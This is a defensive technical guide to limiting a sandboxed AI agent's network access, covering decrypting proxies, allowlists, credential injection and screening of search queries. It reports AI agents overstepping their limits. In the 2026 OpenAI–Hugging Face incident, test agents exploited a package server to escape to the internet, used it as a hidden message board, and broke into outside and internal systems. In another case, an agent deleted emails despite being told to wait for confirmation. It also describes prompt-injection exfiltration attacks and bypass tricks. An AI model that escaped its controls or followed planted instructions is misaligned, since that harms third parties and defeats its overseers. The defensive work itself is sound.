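2. The proxy creates a certificate in that site's name and signs it with its own key.
3. The program accepts the certificate and encrypts its request to the proxy.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, compares it with the rules and may add or remove headers.
5. If the rules permit the request, the proxy forwards it to the real site. It encrypts the reply again before returning it to the program.

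| Part of the request | Hostname check | Decrypting proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname given when the connection opens | Yes | Yes |
| Hostname inside the encryption | No | Yes |
| Method, such as GET or POST | No | Yes |
| Rest of the web address | No | Yes |
| Headers, including credentials | No | Yes |
| Body, such as an uploaded contract | No | Yes |
| Amount of data and time | Yes | Yes |

If the proxy decrypts traffic, the example company can allow only those addresses on the code host that begin with its own account name. The proxy can also compare the two hostnames to detect domain fronting. It can scan the text for secrets, and it can add the real credential to a request so that the agent never holds it.

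### What decryption costs

Some programs reject the proxy's certificate, so their connections fail. They may keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities and ignore the authority the administrator installed in the operating system, or they may accept only a particular certificate for a particular site. Connections that use mutual TLS also fail unless the proxy has the agent's certificate and key.

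People often fix such failures by exempting the program, which also removes the control. Anthropic notes that some command-line tools written in the Go programming language, including GitHub's and Google Cloud's, may fail to verify certificates inside Claude Code's sandbox on a Mac. Its usual advice is to run them outside the sandbox. Both tools commonly hold credentials and connect to services with many customers, so the exemption removes filtering from some of the programs that most need it. For companies with a decrypting proxy, Anthropic offers a setting, `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation`, that keeps the tools inside the sandbox but weakens its isolation.

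Decryption also concentrates sensitive data, because the proxy handles a readable copy of every password, token and document the agent sends. If it logs whole requests, the log becomes a second copy of the company's secrets and will probably be kept after the one-hour tokens in it expire. Logging the hostname, method, size and decision is usually enough. The full web address can contain a secret, so the company should shorten or mask it.

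The proxy's signing key needs at least as much protection. Anyone who obtains it and can intercept the agent's traffic could impersonate any website to the agent. According to Vaughan, Codex stores the key as a file in its own folder. Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer's files by default, so a company that adds its own decrypting proxy there has to block access to the key's folder or keep the key on another machine. The company should install the matching certificate only in the agent's environment, so that a stolen key couldn't be used to impersonate websites to staff.

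The company doesn't have to decrypt everything. Decryption is most useful for the code host, where the URL path shows whether a request goes to the company's account or a stranger's. It is less useful for a site with a single publisher where visitors can't post. The hardest choice is whether to decrypt traffic to the model company, because that traffic contains everything the agent has read but is also the largest flow of secrets. A small company could start by decrypting it without storing the text.

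### Allowing only methods that read

Every web request has a method. GET retrieves a page, HEAD retrieves only its headers, and OPTIONS retrieves a list of what the server permits. POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE normally send or change data. Codex's cloud version lets an administrator permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a leak that this rule would stop. A developer asks the agent to fix a reported bug, and the bug report contains a command that sends the description of the latest code change to an outside server. The proxy would refuse the request because it uses POST.

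The rule works better against unwanted changes, such as a public comment or a deleted file, than against deliberate leaks. A GET request can carry text in its address, as in the earlier example of a picture address that ended with a sentence from the contract. The rule doesn't prevent every unwanted change either, since a badly designed site may delete a record in response to a GET.

The proxy also has to decrypt the traffic to apply the rule, because the method is encrypted. Vaughan reports that Codex's read-only mode turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose proxy protocol, because the proxy can't detect whether an encrypted SOCKS5 connection is only reading.

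The company can't apply the rule everywhere, because the agent's requests to the model use POST, as does the search request shown at the start. Downloading code with Git, the standard version-control program, also normally uses POST for part of the exchange. The rule suits documentation sites and ordinary web pages, with exceptions for services that need more.

### Judging an allowlist entry

OpenAI warns that its domain rules don't determine whether an approved destination is trustworthy. NVIDIA treats every approved destination as a possible route for a leak. Before approving a new destination, a company should ask whether outsiders can receive data there and what the agent could reach if that service had a flaw.

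Code hosts and cloud stores fail the first test because anyone can open an account. If the proxy permits all of GitHub, an attacker can put instructions on a web page telling the agent to upload the contract to their own repository. A wildcard can likewise permit an attacker's account on a cloud store that gives each customer a subdomain of a shared domain.

Ready-made allowlists are convenient but broad. Codex's cloud version has a preset called "Common dependencies", with about 70 domains that developers often need for downloading software, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. These are sensible choices for getting a build to work, but each covers services where outsiders can receive data. An administrator who needs only Python packages would do better to start with an empty list and add the two or three domains that host them.

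For the second test, the company has to consider what the approved service can itself connect to. Some services open web pages on a customer's behalf, and an agent may be able to use one as a relay without exploiting a flaw. Anthropic advises customers who give an agent broad credentials for an approved domain to make sure the agent can't use that domain to trigger other network requests.

The example company's answers might look like this:

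| Destination | Can outsiders receive data there? | What could the agent reach if it were flawed? |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Possibly, if the agent uses an outsider's API key | Any tool or website the model service can call |
| Search service | Its operator and partners receive the queries | Any website, if the service opens pages on request |
| Code host | Yes, anyone with an account | The company's other repositories and automated jobs |
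| Public cloud store | Yes, any customer | The company's other stored files |
| One publisher's documentation site | Only the publisher, through its logs | Probably little |
| The company's own package server | No, if only the company can read it | Everything that server can connect to |

An entry that fails a test may still be necessary, as the code host is here. The company then has to limit it in other ways, such as restricting the path or using a read-only token. The company can leave the public cloud store off the list because none of the agent's jobs needs it.

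Allowing traffic to the model company can expose data, because outsiders can be its customers too. If the company stores uploaded files, a hostile page could give the agent an outsider's key and have it upload files to the outsider's account. A proxy that decrypts traffic can prevent this by accepting only the credential of the organization running the agent.

The package server looks the safest on the first test and may be the most dangerous on the second.

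### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal cybersecurity tests. The test environments had no general internet access, but for some tasks OpenAI let the agents install software through Artifactory, a package server that it ran internally. Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages, and the agents exploited flaws in it to get internet access themselves.

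OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on the package server |
| 26 May | An agent gains unintended internet access during training |
| 4 July | Heavy agent activity causes the package server to fail |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident; it later rebuilds the server |
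| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 10 July | Agents obtain 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 13–19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's internal network |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion |

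The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took production credentials from servers in four regions and copied some private test data into a public dataset. At OpenAI, they gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

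OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July. It isolated the model that had driven most of the attack, delayed some training and added more barriers between its test environments and the internet. OpenAI now wants its network to withstand the takeover of any single supporting service, which the old arrangement did not do.

The package server also connected agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They used it as a message board to share what they had found and divide up the work. A company assessing a shared service should therefore consider which agents use it, as well as which networks it can reach.

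The 26 May access came 54 days before the alert that prompted the investigation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. An internal team had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted the tests, and the agents soon found another way out.

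Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a research organisation that studies AI safety, published a separate 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review does not cover the early warning signs or the later attack on OpenAI's network.

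The example company's agent is much less likely to behave this way. OpenAI was testing unusually capable models on hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. In a later test of its own, OpenAI measured that its usual ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But a hostile page could direct even an ordinary agent to a flawed package server, whose internet access would be just as useful to the page's author.

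The company can reduce this risk by installing packages before the agent starts. Codex's cloud version does this with a setup stage that has internet access, followed by an agent stage that has none by default. If the agent has to install packages while it works, the package server needs its own allowlist containing only the sites it downloads from. The server should have no access to the company's other systems, and the agent's account should be able to read packages but not upload them. A firewall outside the package server has to enforce the allowlist and block access to the company's other systems, because anyone who takes over the server can change its settings.

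## Keeping real credentials out of the agent's reach

Once a request has left the agent's environment, a proxy that decrypts traffic can also add the credential the service requires. This is called a credential-injecting proxy. The agent holds only a placeholder, a made-up string that no outside service accepts. If a hostile page gets the agent to hand over its token, the page receives only the placeholder.

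The method works only for credentials. The agent has to read the draft contract to answer questions about it, so no placeholder can replace the contract.

### One repository request, step by step

Suppose the staff ask the example agent to fix bug 52, and the agent needs to read the bug report on the code host. Beforehand, an administrator gives the real repository token to the proxy and puts a placeholder in the environment variable where the agent's software looks for the token. According to Docker's *Credentials*, the proxy needs to know which traffic to match, which header to write and what value to use. The request then goes as follows:

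1. The agent's program sends the request to the proxy, with the placeholder in a header.
2. The proxy identifies the agent that sent it.
3. The proxy compares the hostname, method and path with that agent's rules, and refuses the request if they don't permit it.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.
5. The proxy encrypts the request again and sends it to the code host.
6. The code host checks the token and returns the bug report.
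7. The proxy removes any copy of the token from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

The agent's program sends this:

```
GET /repos/shop/issues/52
Host: code.example
Authorization: Bearer placeholder-repo-7
```

The code host receives this:

```
GET /repos/shop/issues/52
Host: code.example
Authorization: Bearer 4be1...
```

| Who | Placeholder | Real token | Bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
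| Agent | Yes | No | Yes |
| Proxy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code host | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model company | Yes, if the agent reads it | No | Yes |

The agent can be identified in several ways. *Secure Access Control for AI Agents* (Desai, 2026) describes a product from the software vendor Onyx that recognises each sandbox by its network address and refuses unknown ones. In the example company, only the agent's container is connected to the proxy's socket, so every request on it comes from that agent.

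Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a working version for Hermes, the AI company's agent. Hermes runs commands in a Docker container, while iron-proxy, a separate open-source program, runs on the host machine. A set-up command creates a placeholder for each model key it finds, under the key's usual variable name, so existing software works unchanged. By default, Hermes won't start the container if the proxy is down. If an administrator switches off that check, Hermes falls back to putting the real keys in the container.

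A proxy can also add a credential to a request that the agent sent without one. ZenML's *Credential proxy*, a guide from a company that makes software for running agents, demonstrates this with a mock wiki. The agent sends a page request with no token, the proxy's log records that it added an `Authorization` header, and the wiki returns the page. A reader can list the environment variables in the agent's container during the run and confirm that the wiki token isn't there. The container does hold a password for the proxy, but the wiki wouldn't accept it.

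Placeholders are still useful because some programs check a key's format before sending anything. *Proxy routing rules*, from the documentation for the credential tool Varlock, explains how to give a placeholder the prefix and length such a program expects.

### What a leak gives away

DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model*, written by a vendor of AI software, compares three arrangements by what a hostile page could extract from the agent. For the repository token, the comparison looks like this:

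| Arrangement | What the agent can leak | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed key in the context or environment | The key | Use it until someone revokes it |
| Short-lived token that the agent fetches | The token, and perhaps the means to get another | Use it until it expires |
| Placeholder | The placeholder | Nothing, unless they can also send requests through the proxy |

A source restriction would limit where the stranger could use either real credential. Without that restriction, a thief who acts quickly can use even a one-hour token before it expires.

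The company can combine the last two arrangements by having the proxy fetch short-lived tokens. If a token leaks from the proxy or the service's logs, it soon stops working. Replacing a token is also easier, because the agent keeps the same placeholder.

Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, prefers to give the agent a short-lived token directly. He would use a proxy only for services that can't issue such tokens or can't tie them to a private key. A proxy adds a network hop to every request, has to handle each service's request format, and cuts the agent off from every service if it fails. These drawbacks matter to a business with thousands of agents. The example company has one agent and already sends its traffic through a decrypting proxy, so it has accepted most of them.

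As a last resort for old services, Hartman also describes giving the agent the permanent key and revoking it when the task ends. He advises against this for anything new, because the key stays valid if the revocation fails.

### What the model company receives

An allowlist can't stop a token in the agent's context window from reaching the company that runs the model, because the proxy has to allow traffic to that company. A placeholder keeps the real token out of the context window. If the agent in the NordLayer case had opened a configuration file with placeholders in place of passwords, the outside AI service would have received no working passwords.

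*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that once a credential enters an agent's context, the software can make several lasting copies of it before sending any request to the service it unlocks. The documentation for *sproxy (secure proxy)*, a small open-source tool, advises treating any secret in the conversation as compromised. This rule is cautious, since the model company may never misuse the secret, but its customer can't check what happens to the copies.

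The model company still receives its real API key because it needs the key to identify the customer. In Hermes, model calls that start on the host machine use the real key, and the proxy covers only the container. The example company runs the whole agent program in its container, so the model key needs a placeholder there too.

A badly configured proxy could send a real token to the model company. Agents often quote their environment variables, and the placeholder then becomes part of the conversation, which is included in the body of every later request to the company. A proxy that replaced placeholders anywhere in a request would send the real token instead. By default, Varlock replaces them only in headers. Tying each token to its own service also prevents this mistake, because the proxy then never adds the repository token to a request for the model company.

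People can also undo the protection by giving the agent a real credential themselves. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a tutorial for OpenShell, tells the reader to paste a real GitHub token into the conversation with Claude Code, which sends the token to the model company. At the end, the tutorial links to instructions for a better method, adding credentials automatically.

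### Separating the decision from the credential

In a simple injecting proxy, one program decides whether to allow a request and also holds the credential. Hartman, an instructor at the security-training organisation SANS Institute, divides these jobs between two programs:

1. The agent sends a signed request that states the service, the action, the permissions it needs and for how long.
2. The deciding program checks the agent's identity, the written rules and the agent's usual behaviour. It has no access to credentials.
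3. If it approves, it signs the decision and sends it to the issuing program.
4. The issuing program checks the signature, takes the permanent credential from a secure store and uses it to obtain a short-lived token for the agent.
5. A separate log, which neither program can alter, records each step.

The agent also gives a reason for its request, but the program that approves or denies the request must ignore that reason. A hostile page could get the agent to write a convincing one, so Hartman keeps the text only for investigating incidents.

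The separation reduces the damage a break-in can do but doesn't eliminate it. Someone who took over the deciding program couldn't read the stored credentials, but could approve requests from an agent they also controlled and collect the resulting tokens. Someone who took over the issuing program could copy credentials as the program used them, and Hartman accepts that his design can't remove this risk.

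Hartman published the design in March 2026 as an individual draft that no standards body had endorsed. It was due to expire on 30 September. A company with one agent could apply the main idea more simply by keeping the proxy's rules in a file that neither the agent nor the proxy can change.

### Misuse through the proxy

An agent that holds only a placeholder can still do harm with the real credential. ZenML warns that the proxy in its guide adds the token to any request for the permitted host, whatever the path or method. If a hostile page contained instructions to delete a repository and the example agent followed them, such a proxy would attach the token and the code host would accept the request.

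An agent can do damage without an attacker. Desai describes an agent called OpenClaw that in February 2026 deleted more than 200 emails belonging to an AI safety director at Meta, although she had told it to wait for confirmation. A proxy that added her mail credential to every request would not have prevented the deletions.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* concludes that separating credentials from the agent must be combined with independent authorization, in which something other than the agent decides what each request may do. The simplest form is to give the token narrow permissions. For example, an agent can't delete repositories through the proxy if the proxy's token doesn't permit it.

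Path rules can be narrower than the permissions a service offers. NVIDIA limits an agent's use of Git to one repository with three rules, shown here with the example company's names:

```
GET   /example/shop.git/info/refs*         list the branches
POST  /example/shop.git/git-upload-pack    download code
POST  /example/shop.git/git-receive-pack   upload code
```

The names describe what the server does, so `git-upload-pack` sends code to the agent. Leaving out the last rule makes the repository read-only for Git.

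The same sample policy has two easily missed gaps. It allows every read query through GitHub's GraphQL interface, which uses one web address for all repositories, so the path doesn't show which repository a query concerns. Its section for software packages also lets Python programs reach GitHub without any path rule, so a Python script might get around the limit to one repository, depending on how OpenShell combines the sections. A token that works for only that repository would close both gaps.

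The same path can also be written in several ways. An agent blocked from `/v1/refunds/x` might request `/v1/charges/../refunds/x`, which many servers treat as the same address. Varlock converts each path to a standard form before checking it, and rejects any path it can't interpret with certainty.

A proxy can enforce some limits only if it is designed for the specific service. In the web version of Claude Code, a Git proxy holds the real GitHub token. Anthropic says the proxy checks the contents of each upload, including whether the code is going to the permitted branch, before it attaches the token.

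### Human approval

When rules aren't enough to decide whether to allow an action, the proxy can hold it for a person to decide. Onyx's product lets an administrator mark each action as always allowed, always refused or subject to approval. For actions that need approval, the proxy holds the request without adding the credential and shows the user what the agent is about to do. For an email, that includes the recipients, subject and full text. Any action the proxy doesn't recognise also needs approval, and a request expires if nobody answers it. For scheduled jobs, users can approve specific applications in advance, and the approval ends with the job.

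People may still approve requests out of habit, as Desai admits about Onyx's own product. Hartman suggests limiting the number of requests, pausing after several approvals in a row, and occasionally sending a harmless request that looks suspicious to test whether the approver is paying attention. He concedes that no technical measure solves the problem. Fixed limits can reduce the number of approval requests, and Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission requests by 84% in internal use.

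The example company could let the agent read the repository and upload to a test branch without asking, require approval for public comments and changes to the main branch, and refuse all deletions.

### Credentials in the wrong part of a request or reply

A proxy can leak a credential by inserting it where other people can read it. Suppose a hostile page tells the example agent to post its placeholder as a public comment on the code host. Because the code host is the correct destination for the token, a proxy that replaced placeholders in request bodies would publish the real one. Varlock describes a similar case with an email service, where the real key could end up in a message to an attacker.

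By default, Varlock replaces placeholders only in headers, which prevents both leaks. The default also excludes headers that servers often log or pass on, such as `referer` and `user-agent`. If a service requires the credential in the body, the administrator has to name the exact field. Varlock blocks a request in which the placeholder appears twice in a permitted place, because the second copy could be an attempt to leak the token.

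The service may also send the credential back. For example, a test endpoint that echoes request headers would return the real token to the agent, and the agent's program would send it to the model company at the next step. Varlock removes the credentials it has sent to a service from that service's replies, but a filter of this kind would miss a token returned in an encoding it didn't recognise, and the agent would receive it.

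### Sign-ins and signed requests

Replacing a placeholder works when the credential appears in the request as plain text, and several common methods don't send it that way.

Basic authentication joins a username and password and converts them to base64, a reversible encoding, so a placeholder no longer appears as readable text. Git uses this method over the web. The *Security* page of agent-smith, a project that runs agents behind iron-proxy, says that the agents never hold a real credential, but further down it explains that the proxy couldn't replace a token in a Git request. The developer therefore left a real GitHub token in each agent's environment. Varlock solves the problem by having the proxy write the whole header.

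A program signs each AWS request with the secret key but doesn't send the key, so the request contains no key to replace. Nous Research doesn't cover these requests, or Google credentials from a service-account file. If either kind of credential is in the container, the agent holds the real one, and Hermes shows a warning but still starts. Varlock has an add-on that removes the signature the agent made with its placeholder and signs the request again with the real key.

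Credentials issued at sign-in are harder to keep from the agent because they arrive in the reply and the proxy has no record of them. Onyx's proxy renews tokens itself, so the new ones never enter the sandbox. A person may still have to log in occasionally. The agent-smith software first tries to log in with cookies saved in a browser profile. If they have expired, it sends the operator a link to a web form that accepts one login code. Saved cookies are credentials too, so the company should keep the profile outside the agent's environment.

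When a real credential has to stay in the agent's context, monitoring may catch some leaks. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, looked for signs of credential theft in a model's internal calculations before it produced any text. In controlled experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, this method distinguished harmless prompts from credential-seeking ones with high accuracy. The example company reaches its model over the internet and can't see the model's internal calculations.

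### The proxy as a target

An injecting proxy collects the company's credentials in one place, so an attacker who compromises it could steal many of them at once. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a program that many companies use to send requests to different model providers and that commonly holds keys for many of them. The attackers added credential-stealing code to its published packages. Hartman cites an estimate of more than 300 GB of stolen credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. These totals include much more than the keys LiteLLM held, because the code took passwords and keys from any machine that ran the affected versions.

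Hartman uses the case to argue for a credential broker, but it also illustrates a risk of brokers. His would hold many credentials too, and he rates a takeover of the issuing program as the most severe threat to his design. The example company is still safer with its credentials in the proxy, because the proxy doesn't run commands chosen by a model. But a flaw in the proxy now exposes every credential it holds.

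The proxy needs at least its own user account, and preferably its own machine. Varlock warns that its tool runs under the same account as the agent, so a determined agent could start a process that the tool doesn't detect and fetch the secrets from storage. Nous Research notes that another program running under iron-proxy's account could read the real keys from the proxy's memory.

The company can also reduce what the proxy holds. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes storing only a reference to an entry in a password manager and fetching the credential when the proxy needs it. Someone who steals a copy of the proxy's files then doesn't get the credential, although someone who controls the machine could still fetch it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes Agentic Workflows, which keeps the model credential in one container and the GitHub token in another, so a break-in at one doesn't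 automatically expose both. GitHub still has to trust three privileged containers, including the one that may hold model credentials.

The table shows how far permissions, path rules and approval reduce the remaining risks.

| Risk | Narrow permissions | Path and method rules | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misuses a service through the proxy | Block actions the token doesn't allow | Block requests outside the rules | Helps if the approver reads the request |
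| The service returns the token to the agent | Limit what the token can do | Can block addresses known to return it | Little help, since the reply comes after approval |
| A real credential stays in the sandbox | Limit what it can do | No help once a stranger has it | No help once a stranger has it |
| Someone takes over the proxy | Limit what each stolen token can do | No help, since the intruder can ignore them | No help, for the same reason |

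Narrow permissions help in every row because the service enforces them, even after the proxy has failed.

### Evidence from outside testing

Most evidence that these proxies work comes from the people who make them. Nous Research's *Egress proxy internals* lists about 90 automated tests and a live one that sends a request through iron-proxy and confirms that the credential was replaced. These tests show that the software does what its developers intended, but none of them involves an outsider trying to defeat it.

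A brief search found one outside test of a commercial product. The security company Pluto Security examined Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs agents for its customers. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* explains that the agent's code runs in a sandbox, while the program that calls the model runs separately and credentials are kept outside the sandbox. Pluto Security found that the network controls withstood its testing, and it considers the separate credential store the service's strongest security feature.

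It also found that the sandbox has unrestricted internet access by default. Even with an allowlist, the sandbox can reach some of Anthropic's own systems that aren't on the customer's list. The result applies to one hosted service. The search found no outside test of iron-proxy, Varlock or Onyx, and no measurement of how much credential injection reduces leaks in ordinary use.

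## Screening web searches and page requests

An injecting proxy can keep the repository token out of a search query, but it can't keep the contract out, because the agent has to read the contract. If the agent puts the penalty clause into a query, the allowlist lets the query through because the search service is on the list.

Queries are also harder to write rules for than most traffic. A request to the code host has a fixed form, so a rule can name the permitted paths and methods, but a query is free text and necessarily reveals what the agent is looking for to the search service. The company can choose a search service that retains little data and check each query with a wrapper. It needs a separate check for the addresses of the pages the agent opens.

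### What search services keep

According to Brave's *Privacy policy* for its search API, Brave keeps query logs for 90 days, partly to settle billing questions. Only enterprise customers can choose zero data retention, under which Brave doesn't keep their queries unless legally required to. In *Zero Data Retention (ZDR)*, You.com promises to hold queries and answers only as long as it needs to respond. This option covers its web-search and answer services, but only for enterprise customers who ask for it.

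Brave also excludes queries from its data-processing agreement, the contract that governs how it handles personal data, because it says it can't tell which person a query relates to. Yet Brave tells prospective customers that a data-processing document limits how it uses data from the search service, so a customer should ask which terms apply to queries. Data-protection law wouldn't help the example company much anyway, because it covers personal data, and a penalty agreed between two firms isn't personal data. The company would need a confidentiality clause in its contract with the search service.

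A search service may also pass queries on to another company. Brave claims that some competitors get their results through unofficial requests to Google or Bing and can't control how long those companies keep the queries. Brave has a commercial interest in this claim, but any buyer can ask a supplier whether it runs its own index.

Some services can be used without an account, which leaves the customer with no negotiated terms. Bar-On's *What Keyless Search Really Means for Your Data* warns against using this access for anything sensitive, because some providers may log the queries, train models on them or give them to others. Bar-On writes for Tavily, a search company that offers such access and would like users to open accounts. He also describes an open-source agent whose users discovered that their searches were going to a provider none of them had chosen, because an engineer who worked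 for that provider had set it as the default without telling anyone. The logged trial would reveal a default like this at the example company.

Even a service with zero retention has to read the query to answer it, so the company still needs to check what the agent sends.

### Putting a wrapper in front of the search service

The wrapper should run outside the agent's container and hold the search credential. The proxy should refuse any request to the search service that doesn't come from the wrapper, because otherwise the agent could go around it with a shell command. Each search then goes as follows:

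1. The agent's program sends the query to the wrapper.
2. The wrapper converts the query to a standard form, for example by decoding base64 and removing odd spacing.
3. It compares the query with the company's known secrets.
4. It looks for text that has the form of a credential.
5. It looks for private text.
6. It sends the query, rewrites it, holds it for a person or refuses it, and logs the decision.

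For the third step, the wrapper can store a fingerprint of each secret, calculated with a private key, instead of the secret itself. It then compares the stored fingerprints with fingerprints of the words in the query. A thief who copied the list would have no usable credentials. The proxy has to send the wrapper a new fingerprint whenever it fetches a new short-lived token. The list should also include the placeholders. A placeholder in a query reveals no secret, but it shows that the agent tried to send something it was treating as a credential.

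Comparing fingerprints produces almost no false alarms for long random keys, but it finds only exact copies of listed credentials. The fourth step can find unlisted ones, such as a password that a tool printed from an old file. Many services start their keys with a fixed prefix, which a pattern can match. For keys without a prefix, scanners look for long strings that appear random.

A scanner that checks each request separately can miss a secret split across several requests, so the wrapper should keep the session's earlier queries and check them together with the new one.

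### Two queries from the example company

Suppose the agent finds an old repository token in a log and searches for the error message that came with it:

```
code.example 401 unauthorized token 4be1...
```

Later, the staff ask whether the contract's penalty is harsh. The contract states that the supplier must credit "4% of the monthly fee for each day of delay", and it covers 210 shops. The agent searches for:

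```
is 4% a day late penalty normal for till software in 210 shops
```

| Check | Query with the token | Query about the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Known secrets | Match, if the old token is on the list | No match |
| Credential patterns | Match on a long run of letters and digits | No match |
| Phrases copied from the contract | No match | No match |
| Staff's list of confidential terms | No match | Match on "4%" and "210 shops" |
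| Decision | Refuse | Rewrite, or ask the staff |

The second query passes the pattern check because it contains only ordinary words and short numbers. A search for copied phrases also misses it, since the query and the clause share no run of three words. Someone at the search service could still learn the penalty rate and the size of the deal, and might guess the customer.

The staff's list catches the query because it includes the figures that matter. A rule for "4%" alone would block many harmless searches, so the wrapper should block a query only if it contains two terms from the same document. It can then suggest the agent's original query, "usual late delivery penalty retail software contract". The agent can compare the results with the 4% figure without sending that figure to the search service.

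Some queries have no safe version. If the staff want to know whether the retail chain pays its bills on time, the search has to include the chain's name. A person then has to decide whether the answer is worth revealing the company's interest.

When the wrapper refuses a query, it should give the agent a general reason without repeating the secret. An agent may keep rewording a refused query until one version passes, so the wrapper should stop the search job after a few refusals and alert the staff.

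### False alarms

Staff will soon ignore a scanner that interrupts them too often. Published false-alarm rates vary greatly with the scanner and the kind of text. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) ran scanners on 292,527 lines of code from four open-source projects, most of it in Python. One scanner reported ten findings (0.034 per thousand lines), all of them false, including sample passwords and a web-address template from the documentation. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, reported 0.208 per thousand lines, but most of its findings came from a project that contains fake credentials for testing.

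Compressed website code produces far more false alarms. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a pattern scanner called SecretFinder raised 1,402 false alarms on a collection with 194 real credentials, about seven for each real one. The comparison favours another scanner, SecretSifter. *SecretSifter* (2026), which reports a closely related test, acknowledges that the tool's author ran the evaluation and that all the applications came from one organisation.

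A language model can separate real secrets from false matches in the pattern scanner's findings. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) tested a small model on 3,000 strings that a pattern search had picked out, half of them real secrets. The model's F1 score was 0.985 out of 1. F1 combines the share of real secrets a detector finds with the share of its findings that are correct.

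Secrets are much rarer in real queries than in that test, so false alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose the example agent sends 1,000 queries, one of which contains a token, and the scanner catches the token but also flags 1% of the harmless queries. The staff would get about ten false alarms for one real leak. The 1% is an assumption, since none of these studies measured search queries. The company can measure its own rate by having the wrapper log its decisions for a week before it blocks anything.

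A coding agent will probably trigger more alarms than a research agent because it may search for the identifier of a code change, which in Git is a string of 40 letters and digits that looks much like a key.

### Detecting private text

Software that recognises personal information can help with the fifth step. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a free model small enough to run on a laptop, so the wrapper can use it without sending the query to another company. It marks eight kinds of text: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates linked to a person, account numbers and credentials.

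*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the filter's ability to find credentials depended heavily on context. In program code, it found 96.5% of the credential text, and 75% of what it marked as a credential was one. In artificial examples that contained only a credential, it found 36%, or 71% when a word such as "password" came first. Search queries often give little context, so the lower figures may be a better guide to how well the filter would screen them.

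None of the eight categories covers a price or a penalty rate, so the filter would probably let the contract query through. A company can't add a category in the settings; it has to train the model further. De Bourcy and colleagues raised the filter's F1 score on a set of invented legal and medical questions from 0.55 to 0.96 by training it on a tenth of the available examples. But those questions concerned personal data, and a small company would have to collect and label its own examples of confidential business text. Writing a list of terms for each sensitive document is less work.

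### What rewriting costs

Gurung and colleagues also tested several remedies in their research tasks, where a second model plays the eavesdropper. The simplest is to tell the agent to protect private information. Without that instruction, the share of runs with a leak ranged from 9.7% to 42.9% across six models. With it, the share fell from 9.7% to 1.9% for one model but stayed at about 40% for another. The instruction seemed to work mainly by making the agents search less.

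The other remedies change the queries or the model. These are the results for the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct:

| Remedy | Runs with a leak | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 48.7% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 25.5% | 44.5% |
| Remove names and figures seen in private documents | 11.6% | 48.8% |
| Remove all names and figures | 3.8% | 42.5% |
| Train the model on both research and privacy | 6.5% | 58.1% |
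| That training, and remove those seen in private documents | 2.0% | 57.5% |

The method in the third row is the most useful for the example company, because a wrapper can apply it with any model. It cut leaks by about two-thirds without reducing the number of tasks solved. The wrapper needs a record of what the agent has read, so the agent's program has to send it a copy of each document or a list of the names and figures in it. Removing every name cut leaks further but also removed public names that the search needed.

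After training, the model wrote more general queries. It named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%, and still found the right pages. The example company can't train a model that it reaches over the internet, but it can put examples of general queries in the agent's instructions.

When Gurung and colleagues used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, as the eavesdropper on queries from 100 tasks, the measured leak rate rose from 38.3% to 52.0% for the untrained agent and from 7.3% to 14.3% for the trained one. The rates in the table may therefore understate how much a capable eavesdropper could infer.

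*Need to Know* (2026) found a similar drawback when it tested ways to rewrite questions before they go to an outside language model. One of the more cautious methods often removed facts needed for a good answer. This affected medical questions most, because the answer often depended on the private details. The contract query is easier to rewrite, since the agent can find out what rate is normal without revealing the actual one.

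### The Silent Egress experiment

The pages a search returns bring a different risk, because they can contain instructions. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent automatically reads such a page. The researchers ran a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, on their own computer with a fake key in its context window, and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained instructions to send the key to another server, which the researchers controlled.

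They put the instruction in four different parts of the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the key whole or in pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, for a total of 480 runs. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of them, or 88% (the paper's summary gives 0.89). It never did so in 120 further runs with harmless pages.

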